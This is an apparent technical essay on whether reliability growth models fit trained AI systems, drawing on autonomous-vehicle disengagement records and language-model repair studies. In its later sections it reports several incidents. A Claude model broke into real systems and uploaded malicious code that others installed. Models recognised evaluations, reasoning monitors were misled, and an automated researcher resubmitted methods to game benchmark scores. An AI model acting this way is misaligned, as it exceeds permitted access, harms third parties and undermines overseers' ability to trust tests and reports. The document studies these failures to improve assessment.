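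Hard-example mining concentrates training on inputs that the current version finds difficult. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) generated such inputs instead of searching for them. They trained an image classifier on synthetic images until its accuracy on real ones stopped improving, then steered the image generator towards images the classifier was uncertain about. They added these to the training set and resumed training, repeating the process whenever progress stalled. With 100 classes, 400,000 images matched the accuracy of 3 million generated in advance. With 1,000 classes, 640,000 images did better than 13 million.

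These gains are much larger than those in the pruning studies, but they are measured against ordinary artificial images, many of which are redundant. Returns still diminished in longer runs with 1,000 classes, where increasing the artificial images from 6.5 million to 9.1 million raised accuracy only from 54.1% to 55.1%. A classifier trained on 1.3 million real photographs reached 82.6%. Steering the generator too strongly reduced accuracy, probably because it produced harmful outliers. The difficult examples also changed during training. For school buses, they shifted from unusual colours to unusual shapes and viewpoints, so a list of hard cases can soon go out of date.

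Generating examples avoids searching through millions of inputs, but only for situations the generator can depict. It offers no obvious way to discover a rare kind of input that users have not thought of and the generator does not produce on its own.

### New model generations

Replacing the trained model can bring larger gains than selecting better data for the old one. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned an image model, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, on a selected tenth of CIFAR-10. It was at least as accurate as when they used the whole set. Pretraining had already provided much of what the other 45,000 images could add.

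Progress on longer tasks has been fast as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The task length at which METR finds 80% success reached about three hours in May 2026. Because this measure fixes the failure rate at one in five, it doesn't track how rare failures have become. If failures occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, 80% success at three hours would imply 99% success at about eight minutes and 99.9% at 48 seconds. Real tasks needn't follow this rule, but it illustrates how much shorter tasks may have to be for high reliability.

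A common formula for the error of a neural network, which Novikov discusses, shows why a new generation can improve faster than an old one under repair:

error = E + A/Mᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The model's error is E + A/Mᵃ + B/Dᵇ, where M is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, E is the error that neither can remove, and the other letters are constants. More data lowers only the last term, so a model of fixed size cannot get below E + A/Mᵃ. A new generation can have more parameters as well as more data, but it also faces diminishing returns. If a and b are both 0.3 and engineers divide a growing computing budget optimally between parameters and data, ten times as much computing lowers the removable error by only 29%. Rapid progress then requires rapidly growing budgets or better methods.

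A growth model describes repair as shortening a list of faults, and none of this is repair in that sense. A new generation has different parameters and makes some errors that the old one did not. Suppose an old model gets 1,000 of 100,000 test inputs wrong and its replacement gets 500 wrong, 100 of which the old one handled correctly. The error rate has halved, but the system is less reliable for users who depended on those 100 inputs. These new errors are not in the old failure log, and fitting a growth model across both generations would treat the replacement as 500 successful repairs.

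## Records from deployed learning systems

Companies rarely publish how often their trained models fail in service. Automated driving is an exception, because California requires every company that tests automated vehicles on its public roads to report when a human had to take over. The reports cover years of repeated retraining, so researchers have fitted software reliability growth models to them.

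### What a disengagement report counts

During testing, a driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take control. A disengagement occurs when the vehicle leaves automated mode because the technology has failed or because the driver has to take over to stay safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, in which the vehicle's own systems detect the problem, from active ones, in which the driver decides to step in. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), companies must send the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) annual reports giving the vehicle, date, place and cause of each disengagement, and the distance each vehicle drove in automated mode each month.

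The number of disengagements depends on the drivers' judgement as well as on the vehicle. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles and meets ten situations that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. The drivers take over in nine of them, and on 30 other occasions when there would have been no crash. The company reports 39 disengagements and has one crash. Without changing the vehicle, it then tells its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, and they take over in eight of ten dangerous situations and on ten harmless occasions. Disengagements fall to 18, but crashes rise to two.

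Zhao, Robu and colleagues write in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that drivers probably trust a vehicle more as it improves and pay less attention, so they may miss more of the remaining failures. The researchers consider it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, partly because companies would then have an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety.

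In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) defends the disengagement rate as a plausible first measure of progress because disengagements, unlike crashes, are common enough to analyse. He discusses an earlier study in which crashes in Waymo's test programme rose in proportion to distance driven, with no sign of improvement. He thinks that test drivers had probably prevented many crashes, and that some of the crashes other drivers caused were unavoidable for any automated vehicle.

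### Growth models fitted to the California reports

Merkel used reports up to 2017 from Waymo, which had driven over 1.4 million miles, and Cruise, which had driven about 141,000. He fitted the Musa-Okumoto growth model and the Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off. The Musa-Okumoto curve missed the running total by about 2.5 disengagements on average for each company, and the Gompertz curve by 5.7 and 7.6. When Merkel used only the first two-thirds of the months to forecast the rest, he couldn't obtain a plausible Gompertz fit. The Musa-Okumoto forecast was too low for Waymo and too high for Cruise, but broadly followed the data. These forecasts matter more than the fits because, as the tests on ordinary software showed, a close fit to a running total is weak evidence.

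Zhao and colleagues applied eight growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months and checked the forecasts with u-plots and likelihood ratios. They had only monthly totals, so they placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated this to see whether it affected the results. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated, and recalibration brought the others closer together. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the distances between disengagements are exponentially distributed, the rate is about 0.09 to 0.10 disengagements per thousand miles.

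Hong and colleagues studied four fleets from December 2017 to November 2019. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed the same data by month in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. The last column shows their estimates converted to percentages, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Fleet | Disengagements | Thousand miles | Fitted rate per thousand miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | Change in rate per month (Pan and colleagues) |
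|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 10 to 0.1 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.6 throughout | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Pony AI's apparent hundredfold improvement is doubtful because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that had driven very little.

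For Waymo, the two studies disagree about whether the disengagement rate fell. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected of a Poisson process, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the margin of error by √2.03, or about 1.42. The resulting interval for the change over two years runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 30%. Hong and colleagues had tested whether some vehicles were more prone to disengagements than others and found little sign of it. That test would not detect changes that affect the whole fleet in a particular month, such as a move to harder routes.

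The Waymo data also cannot show what kind of curve the rate follows. Hong and colleagues compared growth models using a score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The Gompertz curve, a finite-failure model, scored 2,769.7, and Musa-Okumoto, an infinite-failure model, scored almost the same at 2,769.8. Over another two years, the rate would fall about fivefold if it continued along the fitted Gompertz curve, but would at most halve under Musa-Okumoto, where it never falls faster than 1/t.

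Both studies' estimates imply diminishing returns. Waymo's total test distance in California grew from about 1.4 million miles to 4.1 million during these two years. The effort factor, here total miles divided by miles per disengagement, rose from about 140 to 205 if the disengagement rate halved, and nearly tripled if the rate stayed constant. The mileage totals omit other work that may have improved the vehicles, including simulation, driving on private tracks and road tests in Arizona, which did not require companies to disclose disengagements.

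Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, separated disengagements by cause for Waymo vehicles that began operating in San Francisco between April 2019 and November 2022. Disengagements that Waymo attributed to software rose at first, then fell markedly after about six months. A power law fitted this pattern poorly. Disengagements due to perception, in which the vehicle failed to detect objects accurately, levelled off after about 100 days at a mean time between disengagements of about four years. Measured by distance, the rate of perception disengagements rose, especially beyond 18,000 miles.

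This levelling off is weak evidence that retraining had stopped helping. Jäger and colleagues measured time from each vehicle's first day in service, but a new vehicle normally starts with software that already includes earlier repairs. A vehicle's age is therefore a poor measure of how much its software has been repaired.

### How engineers repair a fleet

When an automated vehicle misjudges a construction zone, engineers search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, label them and retrain the model on them. After testing the new version, they install it across the fleet and watch for the next error.

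This form of targeted data collection slows down as errors get rarer. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each drive 100 miles a day. If a troublesome scene occurs once in 100,000 miles, the fleet meets it daily and collects 50 examples in 50 days. If it occurs once in 10 million miles, collecting 50 examples takes nearly 14 years. Checking the repair is also slow. If the old version failed every time it met the rarer scene, the fleet must drive the new version for 300 days, or about 30 million miles, without that failure to establish with 95% confidence that the failure has become less frequent.

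Simulation can supply some of the missing examples. Merkel cites press reports that Waymo simulates variations of real events, often starting from situations that led to disengagements. He suggests that this may amplify road testing, because one real event lets engineers test many similar ones.

No one has published figures for how much each round of retraining gained. Jäger and colleagues could not find out which software version each vehicle was running, so they could not compare failure rates from one version to the next. Pan and colleagues conclude that researchers need a field repository that records each failure along with the amount of use, the software version and the operating conditions.

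Records for most other deployed systems are even thinner. Hong and colleagues' review of AI reliability found 126 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports. They linked 72 of these to reliability, and 29 of those 72 involved deaths or injuries. Such a collection helps to classify causes, but it doesn't record how much people used each system, so we cannot use it to calculate a failure rate or tell whether repairs lowered that rate.

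### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues that fixing each surprise as it appears may stop producing useful gains. If most of the remaining risk comes from a huge number of extremely rare surprises, fixing the few that a fleet has met barely changes the total risk.

For example, suppose a vehicle has ten dangerous failures per million miles. Nine kinds of common surprise each cause one failure per million miles. Another 10,000 kinds each cause one per 10 billion miles, which adds up to one more per million miles. If engineers perfectly repair each kind after its first failure, the expected results are:

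| Miles driven | Repairs | Failures per million miles, common kinds | Failures per million miles, rare kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 million | 7 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| 10 million | 19 | Practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 million | 109 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 billion | 961 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10 billion | 6,330 | 0 | 0.37 |

The first 19 repairs cut the failure rate by 90%, and the next 90 cut it by about 1%. After a million miles, most failures still come from the common kinds, so a growth model fitted at that stage could easily fail to predict the later plateau.

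The example assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. A trained model may generalise, so examples of a fallen ladder also help it avoid a fallen mattress. If each repair removed 100 related kinds, the rare kinds would cause 0.37 failures per million miles after 100 million miles, instead of 0.99. The strength of Koopman's argument therefore depends on how widely each repair generalises and how the risk is spread among surprises, neither of which the California reports measure.

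A vehicle may also handle a surprise safely without recognising it. Zhao and colleagues describe relatively simple safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle and need not depend on machine learning. If such a subsystem safely handled 99% of the rare surprises, those surprises would cause one failure per 100 million miles instead of one per million, and nobody would have to list them in advance. Stopping can cause harm, though. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that state lawmakers proposed new rules in October 2025 after automated vehicles had blocked emergency responders, among other disruptions.

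### The mileage needed to show safety

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the usual rule for failure-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle's rate is lower takes

ln 20/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

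without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If automated vehicles have a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, the calculation puts the required test distance at about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 fatal events and automated vehicles about 43. Chance typically moves a count of 43 by six or seven, so a shorter test could not reliably distinguish the two rates.

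Zhao and colleagues show how much a prior belief can change the number of miles needed to demonstrate that a vehicle is safe. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, a vehicle that misses this goal is only just more dangerous than a human driver, which makes it hard to detect. Even so, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, it takes 476 million miles. As with other critical software, the assessor has to justify the initial belief with other evidence.

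Comparisons are much quicker for less serious crashes, because human drivers have them more often. Jäger and colleagues used data from San Francisco ride-hail drivers, who drove 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018 and had one crash per 15,414 miles. If these drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes, they were at fault once per 30,829 miles. An automated fleet could show a lower rate with 95% confidence by driving about 92,000 miles without causing a crash. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, it would need about 510,000 miles.

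### Crash records of driverless vehicles

By February 2024, Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco had driven 1.24 million miles with no test driver on board. Jäger and colleagues counted 21 crashes, and in most of them another vehicle had hit a stationary Waymo. They judged Waymo's vehicle to be at fault in five crashes, up to two of which carried a meaningful risk of injury.

| Type of crash, with the driver or vehicle at fault | Expected in 1.24 million miles at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
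|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 5 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 7.3 | 0 to 2 |

Jäger and colleagues conclude that the driverless vehicles were at least as reliable as human drivers doing similar work in the same city. For crashes of all kinds, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on injuries is weaker. A fleet that matched the human rate would have two or fewer injury crashes about 2% of the time, but that chance would be 26% if all five crashes in which Waymo was at fault had carried a meaningful risk of injury, and the comparison would then show very little. Jäger and colleagues assigned fault and severity themselves, from reports that sometimes lacked basic information such as speed. The vehicles could also get help from remote operators.

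This record still counts against the most pessimistic reading of the heavy-tail argument. A trained model can cause fewer crashes than human drivers while many rare surprises remain unrepaired, because human drivers crash fairly often. Even the human fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 miles per hour, or 270 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for critical aircraft functions. The heavy tail matters much more for meeting a limit like the one for aircraft than for matching human drivers on ordinary crashes.

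A good record in one setting may not carry over to another. In autumn 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called them an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban followed incidents in which the vehicles had driven through construction zones. The San Francisco comparison could not have predicted this, because its human data exclude roads with speed limits above 35 miles per hour. Construction zones are a common hazard, unlike the surprises in Koopman's argument, so a fleet can still have frequent failures to repair when its operational profile changes.

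## Repair experiments on trained models, assumption by assumption

Laboratory experiments can show how much a single repair changes a trained model, which records from deployed systems don't. Most of these experiments use language models, and they bear on six assumptions about repair and use behind growth models. Bishop and Bloomfield think that such assumptions best suit simple, mass-produced programs, because faults in these programs are easy to diagnose and correct, and differences in use average out across their many applications. None of the six fits trained models well, and the mismatch usually makes forecasts too optimistic. The main exception is that one round of retraining can prevent many kinds of failure at once.

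### Faults are separate and countable

After repairing an ordinary program, a programmer can usually point to the lines that were wrong, so people count faults by counting fixes. This count is imperfect. In the radar-tracking experiments, two faults together caused thousands of failures that neither caused alone.

A fault in a trained model can't be traced to a wrong line of code. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, faced this problem after four incidents in cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a Claude model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation,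 despite considerable evidence that it was real.

The engineers searched their training data and earlier models for the origin of this bias and found no single root cause. The bias appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training exercises in good behaviour still reduced it, so the engineers could lower the failure rate without locating a fault.

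The number of faults also depends on how finely people group the failures. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied language models that judge how well a passage answers a search query (*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*). They had another language model sort 4,933 wrong judgements by apparent cause, and 15 categories covered 3,542 of them. An analyst could count those 3,542 judgements as 3,542 faults or as 15, which changes Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, N/(et), by a factor of 236.

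Even a complete list of one trained model's errors would not apply to a second model with the same design and training data but different random starting values. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two such image classifiers. Both were right on 78.3% of test images, but their answers differed on 10.4%.

Engineers can still fit a growth model, because it needs only the record of failures. But the total it estimates is no longer a count of things they could find and remove, and its forecast could be too high or too low.

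### A repair removes the cause

A correct fix to an ordinary program covers every input that would trigger the fault, including inputs nobody has tried. A corrected leap-year rule works for 2100 as well as for 1900. When engineers repair a trained model by adding examples, the model may learn only those examples, or it may learn something more general that prevents failures nobody has seen yet.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how far such repairs generalise. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as an automated researcher and tried to reduce ten known failures in smaller language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For up to 48 hours, it repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the smaller model for about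 half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

The automated researcher reduced all ten failures. For each one, its top-scoring method also beat the original model on another benchmark that the researcher had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the failure in almost every set of simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

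According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one. Human researchers closed 20%, but they had only one attempt, whereas the automated figure is the best of roughly 150. In the earlier Musa-Okumoto example, where each repair removes about 2.5% of the failure rate, an 85% cut would take 76 repairs. A fix that generalises can therefore reduce failures far more than a growth curve predicts, at least for the kind of failure it targets.

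The gains varied, and the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap when Chen and colleagues reran it on sycophancy to see which of its parts mattered. Variety in the tests also mattered, because a method the automated researcher optimised for a single benchmark did not generalise. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had earlier used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

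People had already named all ten failures and built benchmarks for them. An automated researcher cannot optimise against a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as an open problem. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, which their short tests could not cover. In growth-model terms, the study shows large gains on common faults, where ordinary repair also gains most, but does not establish what happens to the many rare errors.

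Retraining also tends to make a failure less frequent instead of eliminating it. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. That is a reduction of about 63%, but a growth model that assumes complete repair would put it at 100%.

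Some errors may be impossible to remove. Hong and colleagues doubt that the reliability of an AI system approaches 1 as testing continues, because the algorithm may contain intrinsic errors that no repair can reach. They point to a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen, who described failures with two independent Poisson processes. The rate of one falls as repairs accumulate, and the rate of the other stays fixed at some value c:

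λ(t) = (rate of removable failures at time t) + c

A small c is hard to detect early in testing. Suppose the removable failures follow the earlier Musa-Okumoto curve, which starts at 10 per hour, and c is 0.05 per hour. After ten hours the total rate is 2.91 per hour instead of 2.86, and probably no unremovable failure has occurred yet. A growth model fitted at that point would forecast a rate of 0.01 per hour after 4,000 hours of testing. The actual rate by then is 0.06, and it can never fall below 0.05.

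Hong and colleagues offer this as a possibility and do not measure c for any system. But a fixed part of the failure rate is easy to imagine. If a camera's image is too blurred to show whether an object is a bag or a rock, retraining on such images will not enable the model to tell which it is. A better camera might, so the limit depends on the system's design and may fall when engineers change it.

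### A repair has no side effects

Capers Jones estimates that even ordinary software fixes have side effects about 7% of the time. Retraining a model can change its answer to any input, so researchers compare the old and new versions on the same test set. A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse.

Yan and colleagues compared two training runs of the same image classifier. The error rate hardly changed, from 30.24% to 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test images went from right to wrong (negative flips). The error rates imply that another 6.39% went from wrong to right (positive flips). An engineer who logged only the corrected images would record thousands of repairs even though the classifier had not improved.

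Dividing negative flips by positive flips gives the number of new errors per corrected error. This ratio corresponds to r, the number of new faults per fix in imperfect repair theory. The studies report some of the flips below, and the rest are calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Change | Newly right | Newly wrong | New errors per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, trained a second time (Yan and colleagues) | 6.4% | 6.4% | 1.0 |
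| The same, with training that favours the old version's correct answers (Yan and colleagues) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, judging search results (Yu and colleagues) | 21.8% | 6.7% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, judging search results (Yu and colleagues) | About 7% | 28.0% | About 4 |

The two language-model updates in the table are extreme cases. Yu and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and changed only the version of the model. With the simpler of two sets of instructions, the share of negative flips ranged from 2.3%, for a minor update of Google's Gemini Flash, to the 28.0% in the last row. The 28.0% fits their accuracy figures only if it is a share of all judgements, although they describe it as a share of the old version's correct judgements. GPT-4o Mini was right between 56% and 60% of the time, so the update lost roughly half of its correct judgements. With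 more detailed instructions, the same update raised overall accuracy slightly and produced only 11.5% negative flips.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips with a method called focal distillation. It penalises the new version for departing from the old version's outputs, more heavily on training examples the old version got right. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, but positive flips fell about as much, so the new version also kept more of the old errors. Their other method, averaging the outputs of many networks, cut negative flips to 1.70% but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

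Individual flips can also be noise, because a language model may answer the same question differently on another try. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked the old and new versions of each model 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. More than half of the questions were too easy or too hard to show a change. On the rest, Llama 3.1 did better than Llama 3 on 34% and worse on 28%, while overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. For an update of Alibaba's Qwen, the figures were 47% and 39%, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. In both cases, about eight questions got worse for every ten that improved. Comparing single answers would have missed 42% of the reliable changes and flagged 25% of the unchanged questions as changed. Studies that use one answer per version can therefore give a fair idea of how many inputs change, but are less reliable for identifying which ones.

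Predicting where negative flips occur would help engineers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points within the same family of language models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. When a flipped multiple-choice question was compared with an unflipped one, the old version had been less confident about the flipped one 74% to 84% of the time. For the programming problems, the figure was only 44% to 64%, and guessing would give 50%. Retesting only the cases where the old version was least confident would therefore miss many new errors in code.

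Sheng and Lu also tried using the old version for the riskiest tenth of inputs. This gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old version also gave wrong answers to some inputs that the new one would have got right.

All these comparisons involve new versions, which usually differ from the old ones by far more than a single repair. Knowledge editing is closer to fixing a line of code because it alters a small part of a language model to change one stored fact, such as who holds an office. Researchers usually check that the model gives the new answer, even when the question is rephrased, and that unrelated answers stay the same.

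The side effects build up as edits accumulate. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods had deteriorated markedly after 4,000 edits and that general abilities tended to decline. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which edited models that handle both images and text, accuracy dropped sharply within 50 edits. After 250 edits, two methods had close to zero accuracy on both versions of one model family. Several methods did much better on recent edits than on early ones, so later repairs had partly undone earlier ones, an effect that ordinary growth models do not include.

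The usual checks can miss serious damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of language model and editing method. Three scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even though every edit had succeeded and unrelated answers looked intact. A more cautious method left the MMLU score unchanged, but Anand also gave the model passages that contradicted its learned answers and measured how strongly it favored those answers. After the edits, the strength of this preference varied 36% less across unedited facts, which Anand interprets as a weaker ability to distinguish reliable documents from unreliable ones.

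*EngramEdit* (2026) gives a more favourable result. It confines edits to a separate memory component, and after 5,000 edits the language model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though the decline was larger on one of them. Even a small average loss matters when the repaired facts are rare. Suppose a language model starts at 80% accuracy and loses the full 4% of that, or 3.2 points, over 5,000 edits. Each edit then adds about one error per 156,000 questions on average, so correcting a fact that comes up less often than that makes the language model less reliable overall. For the same reason, Adams advised IBM's customers against installing fixes for very rare faults.

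Retraining against one kind of misbehaviour can worsen another. Chen and colleagues therefore tackled all ten failures together when they had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and they rejected any data set that made one failure significantly worse. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This suggests that engineers can control the side effects they measure. But in the main experiments, the researchers disqualified a method for reducing general ability only if the loss was statistically significant, so small losses could pass and accumulate over many repairs.

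### Test inputs match real use

Forecasts for ordinary software already depend on this assumption. When Nagel and colleagues changed the distribution of inputs to one program, the failure rate of a single fault fell to about a sixth of its earlier value. Hong and colleagues think that AI systems depend even more on their operating environment, and that their performance can deteriorate as conditions change after deployment, even if the software stays the same. Waymo's trouble with construction zones on freeways is an example of this dependence.

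Users who look for failures break the assumption in another way. Suppose an unusual wording gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, and it occurs by chance once in 10 million requests. With a million requests a day, it causes a failure every ten days. If someone posts the wording online and 1,000 people try it each day, the failure rate rises 10,000-fold, although the chatbot has not changed. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit of 1/(et) for one fault does not apply here, because it assumes a stable pattern of use. Updates can also bring such weaknesses back. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes new versions that still classify an image correctly but misclassify a manipulated copy that the old version classified correctly.

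A trained model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. If a model recognised 20.6% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, the measured failure rate would still be 79% of the true rate. If it recognised 99%, the measured rate would be only 1% of the true rate. Evaluation awareness at the reported level would therefore distort a forecast only modestly, but a continued rise could make test results almost useless.

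Models can also make the opposite mistake. In the PyPI incident, named after the repository where Mythos 5 uploaded its code, the model repeatedly stated that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic's engineers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate could be higher or lower on the real internet.

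Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of the incidents and had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Anthropic has since added one, but adding a test after a failure repairs the test set without showing how many other situations are missing.

### Someone notices each failure

Crashes are easy to notice, but ordinary programs can also give wrong answers that look right, and customers often don't report failures. Errors from trained models are even harder to notice because they can be fluent and plausible.

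Anthropic's search for incidents shows how hard they can be to detect. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed the transcripts of a fourth, from January 2026, which engineers came across only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring, although Claude was judging the behaviour of related language models.

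Such judges can be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviours in tests.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI systems safe could fail in the same way. If AI agents do more of this research, their results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot. The paper does not measure this effect. Its argument applies most to work whose quality is hard to check, and less to the ten failures that Chen and colleagues could score with benchmarks.

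Missed failures distort a growth model in two ways. If people notice only one failure in five, repairs come later, which raises Bishop and Bloomfield's bound fivefold, just as slow diagnosis can. The failure log also contains only a fifth of the failures, so the recorded rate is too low. If the share of missed failures stays constant, the trend is still accurate. But suppose a chatbot keeps making ten serious errors per 1,000 conversations, and users notice half of them at first but only a quarter a year later, because the errors have become more convincing. The recorded rate halves, so a growth model would forecast further improvement even though the true rate has not changed.

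### Running time before a repair still counts

A growth model adds up all the test time, although the program has changed many times during testing. This is reasonable if each fix touches only a few lines. In the reactor experiment that Bishop and Bloomfield used to check their theory, testers reran all the earlier tests after each correction. If a repair is perfect, those repeated tests must pass, so they provide no new information. Bishop and Bloomfield therefore left them out of the running time, except where a correction had introduced a fault.

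Negative flips make such repeats essential for a trained model. Suppose an old version has handled a million inputs without failure, which gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than three inputs per million. If retraining then turns one correct answer in 1,000 into a wrong one, the new version fails at more than 300 times that rate, and the old test record contains no sign of the change. Yu and colleagues found a far higher rate of negative flips, 2.3%, even in their most stable update. They conclude that engineers need to check every update against human judgements again.

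Engineers can reuse some of the earlier work. If they kept the million inputs and the correct answers, they can run the new version on those inputs in far less time than it took to collect them. This gives a direct count of negative flips, which a growth model cannot provide. Rerunning saved inputs works less well for vehicles and for AI agents that act over many steps, because a different action by the new version changes what happens next. Engineers also can't treat the inputs as independent evidence once they have used them to train the model.

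Repeated testing also causes a problem when engineers choose among many versions, because the best of about 150 attempts probably owes part of its score to luck. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the automated researcher had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score. This is like repeating an acceptance test until a program passes. A fresh test of the chosen version avoids the problem, but earlier results cannot count toward it.

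The table compares the six assumptions.

| Assumption | Ordinary software | Trained models | Effect on the forecast when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults are separate and countable | Mostly holds, but faults can interact | Fails: no line to correct, and the count depends on how people group errors | Unpredictable: the estimated number of faults loses its meaning |
| A repair removes the cause | Usually holds | Varies: some fixes cover a whole class of failures, others only reduce it, and some errors may be permanent | Too pessimistic if fixes generalise, too optimistic if they are partial or errors are permanent |
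| A repair has no side effects | Fails for an estimated 7% of fixes | Often fails: some updates create nearly as many errors as they correct, or more | Too optimistic |
| Test inputs match real use | Holds only if testers imitate users | Fails more easily: conditions change, users search for failures, and a trained model may recognise tests | Usually too optimistic |
| Someone notices each failure | Holds for crashes, less well for wrong answers | Often fails: errors can be plausible, and monitors can be fooled | Too optimistic, especially if errors become harder to notice |
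| Running time before a repair still counts | Reasonable for small fixes, but some safety regulators reject it | Weak: retraining can change any answer, so engineers must test again | Too optimistic until the new version has its own record |
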